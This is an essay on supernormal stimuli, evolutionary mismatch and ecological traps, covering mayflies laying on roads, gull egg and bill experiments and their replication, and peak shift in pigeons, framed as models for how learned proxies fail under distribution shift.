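# Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch as models of how learned proxies fail

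## Fitness, proxies and the ways they separate

Natural selection favours traits that increase reproduction, but animals rarely track reproduction itself. They respond to cues, such as the size of an egg or the sweetness of a fruit, that accompanied successful reproduction in the past. When the environment changes, an animal may keep following a cue that no longer brings a benefit, and it may even prefer an artificial version to the natural one. Biologists study these failures as supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and evolutionary traps. Some AI researchers cite them as a model for a failure in machine learning, in which a network learns to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training and continues to pursue it in other settings.

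Mayflies near Budapest are a simple case. They normally lay their eggs on water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light it reflects (light whose waves vibrate mostly in one plane). Smooth dark asphalt reflects the same sort of light. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) describe females, each carrying 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, laying on a dry road beside the stream, where all the eggs die. Before there were roads, a wide flat source of such light was nearly always water.

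### The terms

A selection criterion is what a selecting or training process rewards. In evolution it is fitness, an organism's success in leaving copies of its genes in later generations, compared with others in its population. In machine learning it is a number, either a loss that training reduces or a reward that training increases. A proxy is a cue that a selected system responds to, or a goal it pursues, that correlated with the selection criterion in the conditions that shaped the system. For example, mayflies use horizontally polarised light as a proxy for a place where eggs will hatch. Proxy decoupling occurs when the correlation between a proxy and the selection criterion weakens or reverses in a new situation.

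A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus that the response evolved for, as when a gull prefers an oversized dummy egg to its own. The term applies whether or not the animal loses anything by responding this way.

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that was adaptive in a past environment yields lower fitness in the present one. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, define mismatch more generally. A trait P is mismatched to the actual environment E_m, relative to a reference environment E_r, if f(P, E_m) is lower than f(P, E_r), where f measures how well the organism does, usually its fitness.

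In an evolutionary trap, a formerly reliable cue leads an animal to choose an option that lowers its fitness. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) described such cues, which no longer predict the outcomes that normally followed from acting on them. If the choice is of a place to live, ecologists call it an ecological trap. A trap is defined by comparing the options open to the animal now, whereas mismatch compares the present with the past. A population can therefore suffer from mismatch without a trap, for instance if every habitat has got worse and the animals still pick the best one left.

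The equivalent of a changed environment for a trained system is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or situations it encounters in training and those it encounters later.

### Why an animal need not want fitness

There are two quite different ways to explain why a mayfly lays its eggs on asphalt. One describes the eyes and nerves that turn polarised light into egg-laying. The other describes ancestors that followed polarised light to water and left more descendants than those that did not. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen built this difference into a scheme of four questions in 1963, extending an earlier distinction by the biologist Ernst Mayr. As Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sorts them, questions about a behaviour's mechanism and its development within one lifetime are proximate, and questions about its ancestry and its adaptive significance are evolutionary.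 ("Proximate" means near in the chain of causes; it has nothing to do with proxies.)

Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south one night in late August. His whole evolutionary explanation was that its ancestors had also migrated and had reproduced successfully. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on the language of purpose in biology, points out that this explains the flight without crediting the warbler with any goal, including fitness. The explanation requires only that the behaviour evolved because it led to reproduction, not that the animal is trying to reproduce, though the two claims are easily confused.

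Animals also rely on proxies for a practical reason. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that an animal often has to make a choice before its consequences exist. A bird picks a territory in spring, weeks before it becomes clear whether the territory will feed its chicks. The bird has to go by something it can see on the day, such as fresh green leaves, which is usually at least one step removed from the benefit. Selection can therefore work without an animal representing fitness, although an animal may be able to represent it, as some humans do after reading about it.

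### A formal picture

Let x stand for everything about a situation that the animal can sense, and R(x) for its response, say how readily a mayfly lays at a given degree of polarisation. Let p(x) be how often ancestors met x. Let L(R(x), x) be the fitness they lost, on average, by responding with R(x) instead of with the best response to x. Selection then tends to favour rules of response with a low value of

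Σ p(x) · L(R(x), x),

where the sum runs over all the situations that ancestors met. The loss has to be an average because the animal senses x and not the benefit behind it. For an ancestral mayfly, a given gleam was mostly water and perhaps very occasionally a tar seep.

Suppose that the loss grows with the square of the error, so that L = k(x) · (R(x) − R*(x))², where R*(x) is the best response and k(x) measures how much errors cost. The pressure on the response at x is then proportional to

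p(x) · k(x) · (R*(x) − R(x)).

If ancestors never encountered x, or if errors in responding to it barely reduced their fitness, selection leaves R almost unconstrained at x, however wrong the response is.

This is an idealisation, but parts of it match biologists' verbal descriptions. Griffiths and Bourrat describe the past environment to which a trait is adapted as a set of parameters representing a weighted sum of the environments the organism experienced, rather than a particular place or date. Robertson and Hutto describe a case that corresponds to a small p(x). They note that a trap can last a long time if it covers a very small area compared with the good habitat around it, because it then exerts only minor selection pressure on the population.

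Even in situations that were common, selection can favour a response that is often wrong if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Take a yes-or-no response, such as avoiding somebody who may be infectious. If the chance of infection is q, a missed infection lowers fitness by M and a false alarm lowers it by F, then avoidance is favoured whenever q · M is greater than (1 − q) · F, that is, whenever q exceeds F/(F + M). If misses are ten times as harmful as false alarms, the threshold is one in eleven. At that threshold, an animal that follows the rule perfectly will raise ten false alarms for every true one. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, explain human disease avoidance in this way, including the tendency to react to old age or obesity as though it were a sign of infection. So a high error rate alone is not evidence of mismatch.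 Griffiths and Bourrat make the same point with a water flea that grows armour after sensing chemical traces of predators but ends up in a pool without any. The cue was always imperfect, so some fleas were bound to respond wrongly.

The same eyes and nerves produce the response in both common and rare situations, so the response to something new is a by-product of how the mechanism happens to work. It is therefore not random, even though it is almost unconstrained. Whether it will climb, level off or collapse as a cue grows past its old range can't be worked out from the formula, only by looking at the mechanism. According to *Rapid environmental change in games*, few researchers have tried to explain with explicit mathematics why some animals respond well to sudden change and others badly.

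The formula also leaves out time. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, describe a lag after the environment changes quickly, when gene variants that selection once favoured stay common until selection removes them, even if they now cause disease.

Training a neural network is broadly similar. It lowers the average loss over a set of examples, and p(x) becomes the share of those examples that resemble x.

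### Three kinds of decoupling

A cue can exceed the range it had when the response to it evolved. Robertson and Hutto imagine a bird that judges habitat by shrub density. If someone plants shrubs on a poor site more densely than they normally grow, the bird will settle there in preference to a better site. They call this a severe trap because the poor site draws animals away from good habitat. In the formula, x has moved to where p(x) was zero, and the bird's choice now depends on the mechanism behind its response. A bird whose response levelled off at the highest natural density would find the two sites equally attractive.

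A cue can also stop predicting the benefit while staying within its old range. Suppose foresters spray part of a wood with insecticide. The leaves are as green as before, but the insects that an insect-eating bird will need later in the season are gone. R(x) is still what selection made it, but the loss attached to x has changed. Birds should therefore settle in sprayed and unsprayed wood alike, which Robertson and Hutto call an equal-preference trap. The closest real example they give is the chestnut-collared longspur, a grassland bird. Males arrived no later, and females laid no later, in fields of an introduced plant than in native grassland, although predators took more of the nests in the introduced plant and the surviving chicks grew more slowly.

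Finally, a technology can deliver the proxy without the benefit. A calorie-free sweetener provides the taste of sugar but none of the energy. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary proposals in psychiatry, mentions contraceptives as something that separates mating success from reproduction. Unlike the earlier cases, these need not involve a mistake. A bird able to count insects would presumably leave the sprayed wood, whereas a person who takes a contraceptive already knows what it does.

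Real cases can mix these, with the cue growing stronger while the benefit falls. Indigo buntings favour forest edges, and when experimenters cut clearings with unusually long, convoluted edges, the birds preferred them but raised fewer young there, probably because nest predators like edges too.

### What counts as evidence

The usual complaint about mismatch explanations is that they are too easy to invent. Someone can pick an unpleasant feature of modern life, imagine an ancestral setting in which the trait behind it would have helped, and have what looks like a finished explanation. Loose definitions have added to the problem. Nathan Cofnas's paper *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016) opens with the observation that scientists had generally been working without a clear definition. Yong and colleagues apply the idea to allergies, short sight, loneliness and very low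 birth rates, but they count a problem as mismatch only if present conditions diverge from those under which the trait evolved. They note that anxiety under threat or pain after a loss can be an evolved system working normally.

A serious claim of mismatch therefore needs a known past environment, a changed cue and a measured loss of fitness. The past environment is easiest to establish for something that stayed roughly constant through human evolution and then changed in a documented way. Griffiths and Bourrat's example is the near-elimination of parasitic gut worms in rich countries.

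Showing that a particular cue is responsible usually takes an experiment. Kriska and colleagues laid test surfaces on the road and counted landings. At the height of one evening's swarm, 166 mayflies landed in half a minute on a patch of shiny black plastic ten centimetres square, and none landed on equal patches of white plastic or aluminium foil. Matt black cloth, which was about as dark as the black plastic but reflected little polarised light, attracted almost no mayflies. The swarm followed the black plastic when the experimenters carried it flat but ignored it when they held it upright.

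Showing an ecological trap requires evidence of the animals' preferences as well as a measured loss of fitness, and most claims lack good evidence of preference. Robertson and Hutto reviewed 45 papers that claimed to show a trap or that other authors had cited as showing one. They required a preference for the worse habitat (or at least no preference against it), an estimate of survival or reproduction in each habitat, and lower fitness in the habitat the animals chose. Most of the papers estimated survival or reproduction, but only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference. Five met all the requirements, and two of those had no replication. The most common shortcut, used in 18 papers, was to infer preference from crowding. But dominant animals can drive weaker ones into poor habitat, which then fills with animals that would rather be elsewhere. Many of the 45 studies had other aims,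 so the count is not a good measure of their quality. It does mean that traps are either rare or hard to detect, but Robertson and Hutto could not tell which.

The evidence is incomplete even for the mayflies, which Robertson and Hutto place among their strongest cases. The landing counts compared plastic, foil and cloth with one another, but not asphalt with open water, and the insects swarmed over both the road and the open stretches of the stream. The eggs certainly die, and the evidence for the cue is very good. But the claim that mayflies find a road *more* attractive than a stream is based largely on optical measurements, in which the road's reflection was more uniform than that of the rippling water.

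Lea and colleagues set a comparable standard for human disease. The condition should be more common or more severe in the new environment, an identifiable difference between the environments should explain this, and there should be a known bodily or molecular mechanism. Heart disease fits the first two criteria well. People in subsistence societies have very little of it, and they get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. Clear genetic mechanisms are rare. One example involves variants of the gene *APOL1* that protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. These variants are common in African populations. They raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans, who have little use for the protection where they live.

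### Four questions for every case

Mayflies, people and trained networks have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. One question is whether the proxy fails at all in a new environment, since some animals respond well to sudden change.

A proxy can fail by producing too little response, as well as the excess that supernormal stimuli bring to mind. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists errors of both kinds: animals overuse poor habitat and underuse good habitat, and they ignore new predators and flee from safe places.

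Harm to animals is measured as lost fitness, but the damage to a population depends on more than the harm to each victim. In a computer model from *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015), traps did the most harm when they made up a large share of the habitat, were highly attractive and severely reduced fitness. For people, the choice of measure is itself open to dispute. In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) count human well-being alongside fitness, and the same behaviour can be harmful by one measure but not by the other.

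Selection may correct a failed proxy if the population lasts long enough, but Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that an evolutionary trap can drive a population to extinction before it adapts. An individual may learn within its lifetime if it survives the mistake and gets some sign that it made one. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road gets no such sign. Otherwise, somebody has to change the environment. Kriska and colleagues saw no mating or egg-laying above the pale or rough patches of the road, so a lighter, coarser surface might be enough to keep mayflies off it.

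## Gulls and dummy eggs

Many birds that nest on the ground will roll a stray egg back into the nest. Ethologists used this habit to find out what a bird treats as an egg. They set out dummies and watched which one the bird retrieved or sat on. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Niko Tinbergen described offering an oystercatcher, a black-and-white shorebird, three eggs: one of normal size, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long as a herring gull's. The bird usually chose the largest, which was too big for any oystercatcher to have laid. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

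In the same passage, Tinbergen reports a preference for stronger markings. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with darker brown spots, but they preferred white eggs with black spots when they had the choice. Tinbergen ran the oystercatcher tests himself, but he took the plover result from experiments that Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus published in Germany in 1937.

Many later accounts of supernormal stimuli include these two examples, but the book gives each only a sentence or two and doesn't report the number of birds or trials. The "most choices" could have come from many oystercatchers or from one bird tested repeatedly. The examples show that a bird can prefer an egg unlike any it would meet in nature, but they reveal little about how strong or common the preference is.

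The evidence from herring gulls is much better. Tinbergen's group at Leiden studied them between 1935 and 1949. A group at Groningen, led by his former pupil Gerard Baerends and by Rudolf Drent, then studied them for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 (Ruwet 1999, *L'univers du goéland argenté*).

### Two hundred dummies

The Leiden experiments had suggested that gulls care about an egg's shape but hardly at all about its colour. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) reported that blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well, but red ones did not. A gull that found a red wooden egg of normal size and shape in its nest would repeatedly start to sit down, stop, and peck at the egg. If it did manage to sit, it came to rest, because it could then feel the egg and the colour no longer mattered. Tinbergen concluded that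 the shape set off sitting and the colour set off pecking, so the red egg produced two conflicting responses.

Baerends and Drent published their own egg experiments in 1982, in the second part of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*. According to *Baerends' eggs*, a page from the University of Groningen's museum, Baerends decorated about 200 dummies, and he and his students took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. In the main tests, the experimenters placed two dummies side by side on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the returning gull rolled in first.

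A gull often favours one side of its nest whatever lies there, which complicates the comparison. Baerends and Drent used this bias to measure preferences. They found how much larger an egg on the unfavoured side had to be before the bird took it first, and could then express the effect of other features, such as colour, in the same units of size. They chose each new pair of eggs based on the bird's earlier choices, a procedure they compared to playing chess with the gulls. This probably yields more information from each bird than a fixed series of tests would. But it also leaves a good deal to the experimenter's judgement, and the monograph does not explain the rules for choosing pairs clearly enough for others to repeat the procedure easily.

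The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, and gulls were more likely to retrieve the larger ones. They slightly preferred dummies of normal proportions to those that were too broad or too long for their size. Cylinders and prisms were less attractive still, although the gulls retrieved them and sat on them. The gulls preferred green backgrounds, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown was close to the most common colour of real eggs. Some gulls stopped incubating when they had eggs of the least preferred colours. Speckles made a dummy more attractive if they were dark, small and numerous, and stood out against a light background.

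The museum page's claim that colour and dots hardly interested the birds may fairly convey how much more size and shape mattered, but it oversimplifies the results. The Groningen group found effects of colour that the Leiden group had missed, perhaps because paired choices can reveal a mild preference that does not show when a bird has only one egg to accept or reject. Both groups found that red was the worst colour.

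When the experimenters combined the features gulls preferred, they got a dummy that the gulls chose over real eggs. It was green, densely covered in dark speckles, and 50% larger than a normal egg, with the same proportions. This result is harder to interpret because the standard dummies, which Baerends and Drent had painted to imitate natural eggs, were less effective than real eggs, and the monograph never adequately explains why. Real eggs presumably have some attraction that the painted copies lacked. If so, the gulls chose the exaggerated egg even though it lacked that attraction too.

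### How the features add up

Baerends and Drent's tests with dummies that varied in several ways at once suggested that each feature makes its own separate contribution. The attractiveness of an egg, V, is then roughly a sum:

V = V(size) + V(shape) + V(colour) + V(speckling),

and the gull tends to retrieve the egg with the higher total. In a sum of this kind, green is worth the same amount on a small egg as on a large one, and a gain in one feature can make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that making a brown egg half as large again adds 3 points, painting it green adds 2, and extra speckling adds 1. A green egg of normal size would then lose to a large brown one, but an egg with all three changes would gain 6 points and beat them both.

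The sum is highest for whatever object has the most of each preferred feature, and that object can easily lie outside the range of real eggs. If a gull instead compared each object with a memory of its own egg and preferred the closest match, its own egg would score highest, and exaggerating any feature would make a dummy less attractive.

Tinbergen had described the same principle in 1948 as the "rule of heterogeneous summation", translating a term that Alfred Seitz had coined for his results with cichlid fish. Tinbergen's clearest example was the grayling butterfly. Male graylings fly after passing females and respond best to a model that is dark, close and fluttering. A white model that glided past attracted few males. Painting it dark or making it flutter attracted more, and the two changes had similar effects. Tinbergen compared the mechanism to a reservoir that every stimulus helps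 fill, with the response depending on the total level rather than on which stimuli contributed to it.

The responses themselves do not always add up so neatly. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Hailman showed cardboard models to ten chicks for a minute each. A bill without a head received 7.1 pecks on average and a head without a bill 1.1, but a head and bill together received 19.2, more than twice the sum of the parts. A threshold could reconcile this with an additive mechanism. Let the bill contribute b and the head h, and suppose that chicks peck only in so far as the total exceeds a threshold T. Then

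b − T = 7.1,  h − T = 1.1,  b + h − T = 19.2,

which gives T = 11, b = 18.1 and h = 12.1. Each part shown alone has to clear the whole threshold, whereas the complete head has to clear it only once. Three equations with three unknowns will usually have some solution, so this is no test of the idea. It does show that a whole can get more pecks than its parts put together without the chick recognising it as a whole.

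Tinbergen warned that removing one stimulus may not visibly change an animal's behavior if the remaining stimuli are strong enough to pass the threshold for a response. An experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the removed stimulus has no effect. Female sticklebacks, for example, will mate in red light, which hides the male's red belly. One researcher therefore dismissed the belly as a signal, but females follow crude models with red undersides and mostly ignore more lifelike ones without the red.

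### Large eggs also frighten gulls

The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies, but they also had a weaker tendency to favour eggs of medium, normal size. From the birds' behaviour, Baerends and Drent attributed this second tendency to fear of the larger dummies.

If they were right, two responses were competing. The gull's attraction to the egg kept rising with size, but so did its reluctance to approach, and the experimenters recorded the difference between the two. Similarly, with Tinbergen's red egg, the impulse to sit competed with the impulse to peck. A preference can therefore stop rising for a reason unrelated to recognising eggs. A bolder gull might keep preferring larger dummies well past the size at which a nervous one turned back. Because the fear was an interpretation of the birds' behaviour, exactly how attraction and reluctance each changed with size is uncertain.

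The gulls' preference was also partial, and they still responded to ordinary eggs after seeing a better dummy. Experience could change what they chose. After a gull had incubated a peculiar dummy, it tended to retrieve others of that kind, unless these conflicted with one of its strong existing preferences. Female three-spined sticklebacks show a similarly partial preference in courtship. Given two moving dummy males, they follow the larger one more, even if it is 25% longer than the largest males in their population. They divide their attention between the two roughly in proportion to size.

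### The red patch

The other famous gull experiment concerns chicks. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Textbooks often give a simplified account of the experiment, in which Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours and found that they pecked most at red.

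The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had already found some evidence that the patch mattered. He showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural bill and one with the patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks he took from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the first and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen reviewed this work in his 1948 paper and thought it proved that the patch had an effect, but he pointed out that nobody had tried other colours or moved the patch to the base of the bill.

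Tinbergen and his students carried out such an experiment in 1947. The chicks pecked most at the model with a black patch, not the red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to a design mistake, because his team had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others. If chicks lose interest in a model they have seen repeatedly, red would have been at a disadvantage. He therefore applied a correction to the data, after which red ranked first. In later accounts he described an experiment in which the chicks had seen all the models equally often, but he never carried it out.

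Carel ten Cate, a behavioural biologist at Leiden, set out this history in a 2009 essay. Ten Cate compared a summary of the original data, which the university still had, with Tinbergen's successive publications. Their accounts of how and when the experiment was done, and of what it found, departed further and further from the data. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls in a blog post that Tinbergen left old data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford, and that students on one of ten Cate's courses suggested repeating the experiment.

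In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran two versions of the experiment. They first used replicas of the original models and showed the red-patched one more often than the rest, as Tinbergen's team had done. Red again did not get the most pecks. They then showed every model equally often, in an experiment that Tinbergen had only described. This time the chicks pecked most at red, and the order of the other models stayed the same. As Tinbergen had supposed, the extra showings in the first version had made the chicks lose interest in the red model disproportionately.

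So Tinbergen was right about the chicks and about the flaw in his method. But his corrected figures were weak evidence when he published them, because he had expected the chicks to prefer red and adjusted the data after they did not. Such a correction needs a new experiment to test it, and nobody reported one for more than sixty years. *Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog post, quotes a news story in *Nature* that likened the original work to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary" with each retelling. That describes the publications fairly, but the replication shows that the retold finding was roughly accurate. Acronym Required's *Gulled?*, another blog post about the essay, makes much the same point and asks how many other classic experiments would look as tidy if someone checked the original data sheets.

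None of this bears directly on supernormal stimuli, although people often discuss the two together. Red is the natural colour of the patch, so a preference for red is a preference for the normal stimulus. If the original result had been sound, the black patch would have been a supernormal stimulus, because it drew more pecks than the red one.

### The thin red rod

In a later set of experiments, published in 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck found that herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip than at a model of a parent's head. This supernormal bill became a favourite example because, to a human eye, it looks much less like a gull than the head does.

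Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod might look more like a parent to a chick than it does to us. A gull's bill is flattened from side to side, and a newly hatched chick crouching under its parent sees it nearly end-on, so it looks long and narrow. If so, the rod exaggerates what the chick normally sees rather than the bill's familiar profile.

Ross-Smith (2009) tested the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, using chicks of a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. These chicks also pecked faster at the banded red rod than at the parental bill, so the effect is not limited to Tinbergen's models or to herring gulls. Ross-Smith found little support for the explanation based on viewing angle and more for a link with food. When chicks could choose what to eat, they picked items that shared the rod's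 redness, thinness or white stripes. The rod may attract chicks because it looks like something edible, such as a worm, as well as because it looks like a bill. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works and has no function of its own.

If chicks peck at the rod as an exaggerated bill, it has taken the place of the parent that the response is for. If they peck at it as food, the comparison with a bill is only partly relevant, and the rod may just closely resemble something good for the chick to eat.

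Not all gulls prefer an exaggerated bill, even among species whose chicks beg by pecking. Hailman gave nine laughing gull chicks a choice of bill shapes, one model at a time. The normal bill received 26.8 pecks a minute and a very long, thin one received 20.7, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with so few chicks. Round-tipped bills and very short bills each received about ten. Hailman concluded from other researchers' results that black-headed gull chicks, like laughing gull chicks, peck at a long, thin bill no more often than at a normal one, whereas herring gull chicks peck at it more. The comparison is tentative because the experimenters used different methods and chicks of different ages. Hailman also left out some chicks that barely responded, which he put down to sleepiness or a recent meal.

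### What a wrong choice costs a gull

The experiments show that some birds prefer certain artificial stimuli to natural ones, but not that this preference reduces fitness in the wild. Outside experiments, herring gulls do not come across green eggs 50% larger than their own. The experimenters also recorded which egg a gull retrieved and how often a chick pecked, not how many young survived as a result. By contrast, most of the ecological-trap studies that Robertson and Hutto reviewed lacked a good measure of preference.

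A response that experimenters can easily trigger with a dummy can still serve an animal very well if such objects almost never turn up in nature. Gulls almost never come across wooden eggs outside experiments, though a gull that abandoned its own eggs for one would lose that year's brood. A male stickleback loses little by attacking anything red, because a red intruder in his territory is nearly always a rival male.

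Herring gulls have particularly little need to examine their eggs, because they rely on where the eggs are. In *Nieuwe feiten over de sociologie van de zilvermeeuwen* ("New facts on the sociology of herring gulls"), a report on a colony near Wassenaar, Tinbergen and Booy (1937) described moving a clutch into a hollow beside the nest. The gull came back and sat in the empty nest, leaving its eggs uncovered next to it. Gulls also sat readily on other gulls' eggs, and showed no preference for their own when they could choose.

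One female in the colony laid plain blue eggs, and had probably been doing so for seven or eight years. Tinbergen and Booy put her three blue eggs in one artificial nest and three normal brown ones from a neighbour in another, and swapped the two sets between trials. Neither she nor her mate showed any preference, so years of sitting on blue eggs had not taught her to prefer them, although the observations of the female were rather few.

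Gulls nest in crowded colonies, but each pair defends its own patch of ground, so an egg in the nest is almost certainly the pair's own. A gull would therefore gain very little from recognising its eggs exactly, unlike a cuckoo host, which risks raising another bird's chick. In the formula of the previous section, p(x) and k(x) are both small for gulls, because ancestral gulls rarely found a strange egg in the nest and accepting an odd-looking one of their own did them no harm.

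Weak selection explains why gulls tolerate strange eggs, but not why they consistently prefer green to brown or dense speckling to sparse. Those preferences must come from how the gull's eyes and brain process eggs. Baerends and Drent's additive scheme describes the preferences but does not explain where its weights come from. The psychologist John Staddon had offered one explanation in 1975, seven years before their monograph appeared. He likened such lopsided preferences to peak shift, in which a trained animal's strongest response moves away from a stimulus that went unrewarded.

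A chick that pecks at the wrong thing could lose more than an adult that retrieves the wrong egg, because it has to compete with its siblings for food, but it also discovers its mistake much sooner. Ross-Smith found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of objects, then quickly adjusted based on experience. The chicks that ten Cate and colleagues tested lost interest in a red-patched cardboard bill, which never fed them, after seeing it too often. An adult sitting on a wooden egg gets no such feedback, at least until the egg is overdue to hatch.

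## Pigeons and small neural networks that prefer exaggerated signals

The psychologist H. M. Hanson published the classic demonstration of peak shift in 1959. He rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at a light of a nearby wavelength. He then showed the birds a range of wavelengths and measured how much they pecked at each. Plotting pecking against wavelength gives a generalisation gradient, a curve that shows how strongly an animal gives a trained or evolved response to stimuli that differ by degrees from the familiar one.

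Pigeons trained with food to peck at a 550 nm light pecked most at that wavelength, but pigeons that had also learned to ignore a second, unrewarded light pecked most at a wavelength on the opposite side of 550 nm from it, where they had never earned food. This movement of the strongest response past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one, is called peak shift. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1999) compare Hanson's results for four unrewarded wavelengths. The closer the unrewarded light was to 550 nm, the further the peak moved.

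The effect should also occur in reverse, with the weakest response lying beyond the unrewarded light. This is hard to see in Hanson's data because the birds barely pecked in that region. Norman Guttman avoided this problem in 1965 by first rewarding pigeons at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm, so that they pecked at all of them, and then training them to tell 550 from 560. On average, his six birds pecked least at a wavelength beyond the unrewarded one.

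### Adding two gradients

Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. In his account, reward builds a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weakens on either side of it. Non-reward builds a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response depends on the difference between the two tendencies.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that both tendencies are bell-shaped Gaussian curves with a width, or standard deviation, of 15 nanometres. The positive curve has a height of 1 at 550 and the negative one a height of 0.5 at 560. The net response at wavelength λ is then

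N(λ) = exp(−(λ − 550)²/450) − 0.5 · exp(−(λ − 560)²/450),

where 450 is twice the square of 15.

| Wavelength (nm) | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 545 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The net response peaks near 545 nm, at about 0.64, compared with 0.60 at 550 nm, the wavelength that earned the food. The positive curve peaks at 550 nm and is almost flat there, while the negative curve is still steep. Moving from 550 to 545 nm therefore lowers the positive tendency by only 0.05 but the negative one by 0.10. The peak shifts whenever the negative curve has any slope at the rewarded wavelength, though the shift is only about half a nanometre when the unrewarded light is at 590 nm.

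By the same arithmetic, adding a second unrewarded light at 540, as strong as the one at 560, would move the peak back to 550, although the response there would drop to 0.2.

The example does not fully match Hanson's results. If the unrewarded light moves from 560 to 555 nanometres, the shift shrinks from 4.8 nanometres to 3.8, whereas in Hanson's results it grows. If the two curves are given equal heights, the shift does grow, from about 6 nanometres for an unrewarded light at 570 to 10 at 560 and nearly 13 at 555. But Spence's theory doesn't specify the heights. As Ghirlanda and Enquist complain, it has to assume both the shape of the curves and the rule for combining them.

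### Errors on one side only

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, extended the idea from training to evolution. If accepting undersized eggs was harmful for ancestral birds, and giant eggs never occurred, then the selection pressure against accepting an egg, p(x) · k(x), would have been substantial for undersized eggs and zero for giant ones. The undersized egg corresponds to Hanson's unrewarded light.

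One-sided selection cannot by itself explain a preference for giant eggs, because it does not constrain how birds respond to them. Peak shift gives a reason to expect the response to keep rising as eggs get larger than normal. Animals that have learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one tend to respond most strongly to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does.

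The weakness of this explanation is that nobody recorded which eggs it harmed ancestral gulls to accept, and with enough imagination one can find a harmful opposite for almost any preference. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose a different opposite, the ground around the nest. Ringed plovers nest on brownish-grey sand or gravel. The white eggs with black spots that they preferred differ from the sand in the same ways as their own eggs do, but to a greater degree. This account at least predicts that plovers should choose a normal egg over a plain sand-coloured one, and the plain one over a dark egg with light speckles. The original experimenters did not test either comparison, so Ghirlanda and Enquist call their conclusion provisional.

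Zebra finches are a better case because the negative stimulus is easier to identify. Young finches learn from their parents what each sex looks like. When a male grows up, he prefers a mate whose beak colour differs from his father's even more than his mother's did.

### Why the score keeps growing

Ghirlanda and Enquist's own model replaces Spence's curves with something simpler. It describes a stimulus s as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor cell in the eye or ear. The overlap of two stimuli, written a·b, comes from multiplying their activities cell by cell and adding up the products. If s⁺ is the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ the unrewarded one, the model scores a new stimulus by

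d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻ = s·(s⁺ − s⁻).

This scorer is linear because the score is a weighted sum, with each receptor's weight fixed at the difference between its activity under s⁺ and under s⁻.

Now take the straight line that runs from s⁻ through s⁺ and out the other side. A point on it is s(x) = x·s⁺ + (1 − x)·s⁻, so that x = 0 is the unrewarded stimulus, x = 1 is the rewarded one, and x = 2 is as far again beyond it. Putting this into the score gives

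d(s(x)) = ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖² · x + a constant.

The term ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖² is a squared distance, so it is positive whenever the two stimuli differ. The score therefore rises at a steady rate along the whole line, including beyond x = 1.

For instance, an animal might have two receptors, with an unrewarded stimulus s⁻ = (0.2, 0.5) and a rewarded stimulus s⁺ = (0.4, 0.5). The second receptor responds to the constant background. The weights are (0.2, 0), so the unrewarded stimulus scores 0.04 and the rewarded one 0.08. A stimulus of (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.12, and one that drives the first receptor to its limit scores 0.20. The scores keep rising because the rule encodes the direction from the unrewarded class to the rewarded one but not where the rewarded class ends.

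If responses depended on resemblance to s⁺, they would instead weaken in every direction away from s⁺. Ghirlanda (2002) points out in *Intensity generalisation* that this intuitive idea is hard to reconcile with how animals react to changes in intensity.

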